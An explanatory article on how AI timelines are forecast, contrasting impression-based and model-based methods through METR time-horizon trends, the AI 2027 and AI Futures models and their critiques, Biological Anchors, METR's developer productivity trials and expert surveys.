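# Impressions versus measurement in AI forecasting: will progress plateau or continue, and how to tell

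## Forecasting by impression and forecasting by measurement

AI forecasting means estimating how capable artificial intelligence will become, and when. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level of ability. Forecasters use different levels, such as AI that does nearly all paid work or AI that could replace the research staff of an AI company. Governments, companies and charitable funders plan around these dates, which range from next year to the next century.

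Much of the disagreement is about what kind of evidence can support a predicted date. Critics say that people with confident short timelines settle on a year from impressions, or "vibes", after trying a new model and talking to excited colleagues. Defenders answer that measured trends also support short timelines. Their favourite evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and found that the length of task AI models could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) reported that newer models tested during 2025 had kept to the trend.

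Both sides published on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to stand in for a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. Stanford's AI100, which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, released its third report. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarises the panel's view that scaling, the use of ever more data and computing, is reaching its limits. Twelve days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published internal measurements of its models, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took them as evidence against a stall.

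Forecasting by impression is defensible because people form most of their beliefs on hard questions this way and often do well by it. Someone who has twice found mould on damp clothes doesn't need a model of humidity to know to hang up the next load. There is also nothing wrong with adopting a view because someone else argued for it well, since few people have the time to build a forecast from scratch.

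The reply is weaker for AI forecasting than for mould. A person who is careless with damp clothes discovers the mistake within days, but no forecaster has ever watched AI automate an economy, so none has been able to learn from experience what the year before looks like. When members of a community defer to one another, they can all end up believing in a date that none of them has checked. One rough test is whether a person can discuss the counterexamples and say what would change their mind, or can only repeat the sentences that usually go with the conclusion. Someone who fails this test may still be right about the date, but their confidence adds little to the evidence.

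Confident predictions of a plateau are open to the same charge. The forum post *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will plateau. It bases this mainly on a theory that human thinking comes in two "complexity classes", deep and shallow, and that the models are good at only one of them. The theory may be right, but it is a personal view of how thought works and isn't based on a measured trend. In the comments, one reader answered the complaint that "it's all just vibes" by pointing out that AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, relies heavily on METR's data.

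Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* asks of sceptics who claim that AI will level off before some worrying threshold, "what is their model?" It asks whether they have worked out how fast data centres will grow or how fast algorithms improve. Some sceptics do argue from data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular extrapolations with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds the extrapolated task lengths far too long. Whether a forecaster predicts short or long timelines is therefore a poor guide to whether they relied on impressions or measurement.

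### Numbers do not make a model

An impression-based forecast is a person's estimate based on their overall sense of progress, with no stated calculation. A model-based forecast applies a stated formula to stated data and assumptions, some of which may be judgements.

A forecast can be precise, consistent and scorable and still be an impression. Suppose a forecaster announces a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 80% by 2040. A reader cannot find out why the 50% date is 2031 rather than 2036, and no new measurement would require the forecaster to move it by any particular amount.

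A colleague reasons differently. Say that today's best model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, that this length doubles every six months, and that "human-level" means tasks of one working month, or 160 hours. The wait is then

6 × log₂(160 ÷ 16) ≈ 6 × 3.3 ≈ 20 months.

Anyone can rerun this calculation with different assumptions. A doubling time of seven months gives a forecast of 23 months. Keeping the original six months but raising the threshold to one working year, about 2,000 hours, gives 42. The forecast still depends on the colleague's judgement, since the choice of threshold moves the date far more than the disagreement over doubling times does, but a critic can now see that choice and challenge it.

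When a stated model fails, its makers can also measure the error. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts from a formal model. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026. METR then published an estimate for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which Lifland and colleagues took to imply a factor of 1.7. They knew at once how badly the model had missed, and looked for the faulty part.

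In practice, forecasters mix the two methods. Lifland and colleagues ran several calculations, one of which uses an explicit formula to extrapolate from impressions, namely workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, and arrives at mid-2028. They also give "all-things-considered" forecasts, which are people's judgments after weighing the calculations.

There is a respectable case for keeping some judgement. The research group Epoch AI has published an argument that extrapolating from past data is often the more reliable method for tasks AI already does at some minimal level, but that reasoning about the tasks themselves is preferable for those AI cannot do at all, since there is hardly any record to extrapolate from. On this view, most of the future economic value lies in tasks AI cannot yet do, so a forecaster who only extrapolates will badly underestimate what is coming.

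### How developers train models and how researchers measure them

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a short word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, and sees most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this stage teaches skills such as solving science problems, writing code and being helpful. Reinforcement learning suits subjects where a computer can check the answer. According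 to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review, it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is less well defined.

Both stages use computing, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses ten times as much computing as a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

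Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that loss misses everything that happens after pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare between companies that cut text into tokens differently or train on different data.

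The other common measures assess what a finished model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, often the percentage solved. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Wijk and colleagues put it at around 110 minutes for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI likens it to an IQ test and warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with another model's.

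Charts of these quantities often have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the marks for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line on such an axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line becomes less steep, the quantity may still be growing by the same amount at every step, as in the series 10, 20, 30, 40.

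### Plateau, slowdown, saturation and diminishing returns

People who say that AI is "hitting a wall" may mean any of four things. A plateau means that capability stops rising on a measure that still has room to rise. A slowdown means that capability keeps rising, but more slowly than before. Saturation means that models score so close to the maximum on a test that it stops being informative. Diminishing returns means that each equal increase in input produces a smaller improvement than the last.

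All four occur in this invented series, in which the capability index has no upper limit.

| Year | Computing used | Capability index | Time horizon (hours) | Old test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 110 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 4 | 88 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 130 | 8 | 98 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 135 | 11 | 99 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 140 | 16 | 100 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 140 | 16 | 100 |
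| 8 | 1,000,000 | 140 | 16 | 100 |

Returns diminish from the beginning. The first 10-point gain on the index takes 9 extra units of computing, the next takes 90 and the one after that takes 900. The index still climbs 10 points a year because the developers multiply their computing by ten every year. To argue from diminishing returns that progress is about to slow, one therefore also needs a reason to think that the inputs will stop growing so fast.

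Progress slows to 5 points a year in years 5 and 6 because the developers take two years to increase computing tenfold. The method still works as well as before, since a tenfold increase still adds 10 points. The plateau comes in years 7 and 8, when computing rises a hundredfold and the index stays at 140.

Someone who watched only the old test would have misjudged progress twice. Between years 4 and 6 its score rises only from 98 to 100, which looks like a plateau, while the index gains 10 points. When progress really does plateau, the test can't show it, because the score is already at its maximum. Real tests also saturate quickly, usually within one to three years according to Epoch AI, which built the ECI partly to get around this problem. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that AI agents solved 93% of the problems in a test of cybersecurity skills, up from 15% in 2024, so even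 a much better model could gain at most 7 more points. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, so a flat score there would be evidence of a real plateau.

Constantin reports the AI100 panel's warning that new high-quality data is running short and that computing for the most advanced models costs too much. These limits on inputs could slow progress. But the panel expects the next phase to draw on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason, which does not amount to predicting that capability will stop rising.

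### Why "exponential" needs a scale

In the first four years of the table, the capability index rises linearly (100, 110, 120, 130), while the time horizon rises exponentially (1, 2, 4, 8 hours). Both columns describe the same models, and every 10-point increase on the index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon. Whether progress in those years was exponential therefore depends on which scale is used.

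The real measures differ in a similar way. METR describes a steady exponential rise in time horizons, while Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale on which, in theory, a 10-point jump is equally "impressive" wherever it happens. Neither is obviously the true scale of capability. If hours were the true scale, a single release that doubled the time horizon would add as much capability as all previous progress since the first computers, which is hard to believe. The ECI's even spacing depends on the formula that converts benchmark scores into points. A different formula could keep the models in nearly the same order but change the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

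Scores on the old test follow a third shape, a sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. They follow it even while the index rises in a straight line. Epoch AI fits sigmoids to real benchmarks to translate an ECI value into an expected score. One benchmark's scores may therefore level off only because percentages end at 100. Even so, "exponential" and "sigmoid" are not interchangeable. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes the AI commentator Ethan Mollick, who wrote of exponential improvements and once added that "technically" the improvement was logistic, or sigmoid. The objection is fair, because a logistic curve levels off at a finite value and an exponential does not.

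Claims that progress has plateaued depend less on the choice of scale than claims about its speed. The index and the time horizon are both flat in years 7 and 8, and any other scale that ranked the models the same way would be too. From year 2 to year 4, the index gains 20 points and the horizon gains 6 hours. From year 4 to year 6, the index gains 10 points and the horizon gains 8 hours, so progress slows by half as measured by the index but speeds up by a third as measured by the horizon.

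Whether AI progress seems to have plateaued can depend on the measure used. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A forecaster with only the loss figures would have concluded that OpenAI had stalled. Since early 2026, however, OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

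## How much judgement sits inside published AI timelines

The best-known model-based forecast of AI progress is in AI 2027, a scenario that a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, released in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who built its timelines model with Nikola Jurkovic.

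The AI 2027 team settled on 2027 before its model was finished. When the project began, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, was 2027, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after that date. By publication his median had moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and because it "would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo says the original median came from arguments about training AI agents and from a crude early version of one of the calculations. The finished model served mainly as a check, and the team would have rewritten the story if it had made 2027 look implausible.

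### What went into AI 2027's model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 copies of this system for every human research engineer it employs, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler of the paper's two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons, using the horizon at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%.

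| Input | Central value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | A weighing of measured trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Judgement |
| Chance that doublings keep getting faster | 45% (Lifland), 40% (Jurkovic) | Judgement |
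| How much faster, if they do | Each takes 10% less time than the last | Judgement |
| Extra time to become cheap and fast enough | 4 months | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | Judgement |

The two forecasters' estimates of the horizon a superhuman coder needs differ by a factor of 80. Jurkovic's estimate is 1.5 months of working time, or 250 hours, which is ten doublings from a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's is ten years, or 20,000 hours, which is a little over sixteen doublings, and his 80% range runs from one month to 1,200 years. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, models would reach Jurkovic's threshold in 45 months and Lifland's in 73.

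If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, however, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Jurkovic's wait falls to 29 months and Lifland's to 37, so the gap between them shrinks from more than two years to eight months. The choice of curve matters more than the choice of threshold, and both are judgements. The full model shortens the wait further because it includes the assumption that AI will speed up AI research in the meantime.

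Lifland put more weight on the second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and adds the estimated time needed to gain each ability still missing. One such ability is working without ready-made feedback such as automatic tests. Lifland estimated that this would take 6 months, Jurkovic 3, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch 18. To get his range, Lifland guessed several multipliers and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine them. He kept the result, 0.8 to 45 months, because it "seems roughly right".

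With Lifland's inputs, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second gave December 2028. He then moved his own forecast to 2030 to account for factors outside the models. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### titotal's objections and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied at length that December in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

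titotal's main target was the faster-than-exponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had defended it partly by pointing to METR's recent data, in which horizons had doubled every 3.5 months instead of every 7. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks was a smaller step than going from one day to two. titotal answered that the recent speed-up might be a blip, and that AI models, which learn from examples, have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. Neither argument supports a figure of exactly 10%, and the original model attached no uncertainty to it.

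Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their case for faster-than-exponential growth was underdeveloped, but decided that such growth deserved more than the 45% probability they had given it. An AI that beats human coders at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential before such an AI can arrive. This argument is correct, but it doesn't establish when the speedup begins, and the forecast depends on it beginning within the next ten or fifteen doublings.

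Their other argument is that long projects all draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at some long projects should improve at most of them. Lifland tried to quantify this effect by rating how hard various jumps in task length felt, without looking at what the ratings implied. One comparison implied that each doubling of task length needs 7% less progress than the one before, and another implied 30%. The group's next model uses 8%. Lifland doesn't regard these ratings as strong evidence, but the forecast depends heavily on the steepening they were meant to estimate. With median inputs, the original model gives January 2027 on the steepening curve and September 2028 on a plain exponential.

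titotal also showed that the starting point hardly matters on this curve. The doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 45 months. Suppose that today's AI could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, which no one would call a capability at all. That adds about 36 doublings. On a plain exponential they would take more than 13 years, but on the steepening curve they delay Lifland's ten-year threshold by only about eight months.

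AI Futures Project replies that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, a much weaker AI must also start with a much longer doubling time. By that rule, the 15-nanosecond system would need about 16 years for its first doubling. This removes the absurd result, but it also means that the inputs depend on each other, so a reader can't vary them one at a time. Lifland had already changed this part of the model in May 2025, when he made the chance of steepening rise with the time horizon and replaced the 10% with a range.

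The most productive objection came from titotal, who ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that the steepening curve missed METR's earlier measurements. The model also implied that AI had been slowing research down a few years before, though Jurkovic estimated that it had helped slightly. The cause was a bug. In the model, AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. Halfway between, the code gave a factor of 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended.

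Fixing the bug moved the median back by nine months. It also made the steepening curve fit the past much better and the exponential fit worse, but AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was largely luck, since no one had tested it before publication. It also doesn't think the fit should count for much either way, because the measurements are few and noisy. That is fair, but it means the case for the steepening curve depends almost entirely on the conceptual arguments.

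titotal made the same point about the data by fitting two different curves to METR's figures, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the past closely. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

They also dropped the RE-Bench step from their later model, and now say it had little point. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, which put human-level performance in 2026, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen by hand. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

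The changes, together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo conclude that 2027 remained a serious possibility, which is true at 30%. But corrections alone, without any change in the world, moved the headline date by more than two years in a model that hundreds of thousands of people had heard about.

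### Biological Anchors and the parameter that was too low

An earlier model erred in the opposite direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a report known as Biological Anchors, which forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system. She then estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement, and looked for the year when developers would have enough computing. Her median forecast was 2050.

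Timelines depend heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers need a millionfold improvement, or about twenty doublings, and their computing doubles every year. If better algorithms halve the requirement every three years, the wait is 20 ÷ (1 + ⅓) = 15 years. If they halve it every eight months, the wait is 20 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 8 years, even with the same starting estimate of what a brain-like system needs.

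Scott Alexander attributes most of the report's error to this parameter in his 2026 retrospective. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, he says that Cotra relied on the only study of algorithmic progress then available, that the study's figure was far too low, and that nearly everything else in the report was about right.

One commenter suspected a different cause, that the answer may have been "more or less already written by social pressures and vibes". If so, a correct figure for algorithms would only have led Cotra to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander had considered this but doubted it. Cotra had little room to choose because she had only one study to draw on. She had openly rounded its figure down, but rounding it up would still have left the forecast far too late.

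The commenter replied that when Cotra later shortened her timelines, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress. She attributed the changes mostly to further thought and conversation, and less to events in the world. So a reasonable person could have chosen other settings in 2020 that would have given an earlier date. This doesn't show that anyone chose settings to get a particular date, and the commenter admitted that this suspicion is very hard to disprove.

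Cotra had written the faulty number down, so people could find it once better data arrived. The same thing happened to Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a descendant of the report. It originally gave 2040, and with updated figures for computing and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The AI Futures Model and its moving medians

At the end of December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues replaced AI 2027's model with the AI Futures Model. The first of its three stages ends with an "automated coder", AI so capable that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The second adds research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and ends with a "superhuman AI researcher" that makes the human research staff obsolete. The third ends with superintelligence.

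The first stage still extends METR's trend and requires a guess about which time horizon is enough. The model then adjusts the curve for slower growth in computing and staff, for AI's help with research, and for doublings that get easier. AI Futures Project says that only some of the values come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". When Kokotajlo replaced the steepening curve with a plain exponential and changed nothing else, the forecast arrival of the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

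Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. His 80% range ran from 2027 to 2085.

The forecasts have changed a good deal since then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April 2026 medians, as well as the December figures in the form used here. Lifland and colleagues give the medians for August and November.

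| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone changes partway down the table, and a superhuman researcher is harder to build than an automated coder. Forecasts therefore moved earlier during 2026 by more than the years alone show.

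The April change was based partly on measurements and partly on impressions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. AI company researchers whom the authors respect also kept saying that automated research was close, though the authors gave this little weight.

By August the group had lost some of its faith in time horizons, which Naam also thinks give inflated task lengths when extrapolated. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2 at the time, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to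 an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months,

and points to the spring of 2028.

The threshold is easier to defend than a time horizon of ten years, but the current uplift is surprisingly uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. If Kokotajlo's other two inputs stay the same, an uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of about 44 months and an uplift of 4 gives about 13, so the forecast could fall in 2030 or 2027 depending on which estimate one uses.

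Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs to all three calculations. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that the authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm" their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the output of the simple uplift calculation before setting his. Biological Anchors drew the same suspicion, but here the forecasters raised it themselves.

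The November update followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR investigated for eleven weeks with access to internal data and staff, and estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

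To get from there to AI's own contribution, one needs to know how much of the extra speed came from AI. METR guessed perhaps 80%, and labelled it a guess. A rate of 1.9 then gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7,

the factor that Lifland and his colleagues called very unexpected. With a share of 40% the factor is about 1.4. If scores were really rising only 1.1 times as fast, it is below 1.1 whatever the share.

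Outsiders can't check the 80% figure very well. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but 凤凰网 reports that the public version of the document leaves out the supporting evidence. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written their update quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought such errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. A real measurement prompted the shift to 2027, but the size of the shift depends on a guess about one company.

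### Whether a poorly grounded number is worth having

Forecasters could respond to these problems by not giving dates at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the general case for this in a 2024 essay about estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A probability can rest on how often similar things have happened, on a well-tested theory, or on someone's judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar cases and no such theory, so estimates of it rest on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a number on that judgement makes it look more rigorous than it is, and that governments should not use such numbers to justify burdensome restrictions.

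Timelines have a somewhat firmer basis, because forecasters can at least extend a trend. But no past case shows what time horizon or uplift amounts to an automated coder, so that part of the forecast has the weakness they describe. titotal similarly concluded that people should not plan their lives around models that lack both a strong theory and a record of success, and that precise yearly forecasts mostly create overconfidence.

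Presentation makes this worse. Many readers of AI 2027 saw a curve that its authors also used to argue that new models were on track. The curve was a simplified illustration, not output from the timelines model, and the code that drew it had a bug. AI Futures Project apologised, but added that the model's real central path was lower in 2025, so the new models' results would have looked even better against it.

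Lifland answers the larger objection by arguing that people who refuse to state a judgement still act on one. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to weigh paying now against benefits spread over decades. Ignoring AI because forecasts are speculative means acting as though it is far away, while avoiding all long commitments because the future is so uncertain means acting as though it might be close. Citing "extreme uncertainty" doesn't resolve the choice either, since it could mean an equal chance in each of the next thousand years or a real chance in the next three.

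This seems right for the student, who has to choose something. It gives less support for stating precise medians, because the student may only need to know whether the chance of a useless degree is nearer 10% or 50%. It also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about governments. A person may act on a hunch at their own risk, but a government that restricts other people owes them reasons they can examine. A bare probability doesn't include those reasons, but a model does, provided that its readers can see which inputs are guesses.

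A formal model doesn't necessarily give a better date than a hunch. In December 2025 Kokotajlo felt that full coding automation was no more than five years away, and that events would follow AI 2027 a year or two late. The new model gave later dates, and he mostly deferred to it. Within a year the group's forecasts had moved back towards the earlier dates.

The hunch might have been the better forecast, but a critic could do little more than agree or disagree with it. With the December model, critics could dispute specific assumptions. Using median inputs, it put the superhuman coder five years later than the old model had, and AI Futures Project could break down the difference. About two years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. New estimates for other parameters, slower growth in computing and staff, and the computing used by experiments each added about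 one year. A reader who expects computing and staff to keep growing at the old rate can subtract about one year and keep the rest of the change.

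## Expert surveys and the graded record of predictions

Kokotajlo's hunch may have beaten his group's model, but one case is weak evidence of how far to trust impressions of AI. A better test is to collect people's impressions of something and have it measured independently. METR did this in early 2025 to find out whether AI tools were making programmers faster at the time, which sounds much easier to judge than the future.

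### The developer trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The programmers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

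The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their working time by 19%. The researchers also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. Their predictions were even further off, with the economists expecting a 39% saving and the machine learning specialists 38%.

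The developers' predicted times correlated fairly well with the actual ones (0.64 for tasks with AI), so they knew which jobs would be long. But they misjudged the effect of AI, probably because they did each job either with AI or without it and never saw how long the other way would have taken. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

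The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI, because the developers worked on old projects that averaged over a million lines of code and that they knew well. Becker and colleagues think AI could still speed up work on small new projects. The trial also measured how useful AI was at one time, not how fast it was improving, so a person could overrate every model they try and still be right that each one is better than the last.

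METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reported that the ten who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less, though both results are consistent with no effect. By then the method was failing. More and more developers refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

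The missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR regards its figures as a likely lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analyses the same data and estimates an overall speed-up of about 6%, rising to 20% on assumptions chosen to favour AI. The refusals show how much developers value the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools make developers faster, since those in the first trial were also convinced that AI was saving them time.

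Errors in self-reported speed-ups matter for the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which start from how much AI speeds up engineers. The group compared Anthropic staff's own estimate of a speed-up of 4 with the 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's second trial. In the first trial, developers believed AI had sped them up by a factor of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.80), but the true factor was 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overstated it by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their 4 becomes 2.7, and Kokotajlo's formula gives a wait of 17 months instead of 13. Nobody knows whether the error carries over to different people and better tools, but an error of that size would move this forecast by only four months. METR (2026) has since run a survey in which it asked separately about speed and about the value of the work produced. METR calls surveys "flawed but useful" and says the main flaw is that people find it hard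 to answer complex questions about quantities accurately.

### Underestimating exponential growth

The developers overrated AI, but a much older finding suggests that people will underestimate its future progress. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) asked people to continue a rising series of numbers by intuition. One series, presented as a pollution index, ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so five steps later the index would be near 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the subjects to give an answer below a tenth of the correct value. Mathematical training helped only slightly. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found the same mistake among Americans judging the spread of COVID-19 in March 2020, and that warning people about it improved their estimates.

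The bias would cause very large errors in AI forecasts. Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour and has been doubling every seven months, so it grew by about 42 minutes over the past year. Someone who expects it to grow by another 42 minutes every year will predict a time horizon of four and a half hours in five years, while continued doubling would give about 380 hours.

But the 1975 subjects had a right answer to find because their numbers came from a formula, and AI progress over the next five years isn't guaranteed to follow any formula. The bias explains why people may fail to see where an exponential trend leads, but it's no reason to think the trend will last. It also shouldn't much affect a forecaster who uses a chart with a logarithmic axis.

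### Asking the experts

In late 2023, AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The two dates should be close, since occupations are made up of tasks, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

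The two questions described nearly the same event, yet the answers were 69 years apart, and either date can be quoted as "what experts think". The gap suggests that most respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. The answer to the question about tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, held in 2022 before ChatGPT came out, so the wording made about five times as much difference as the time between the surveys.

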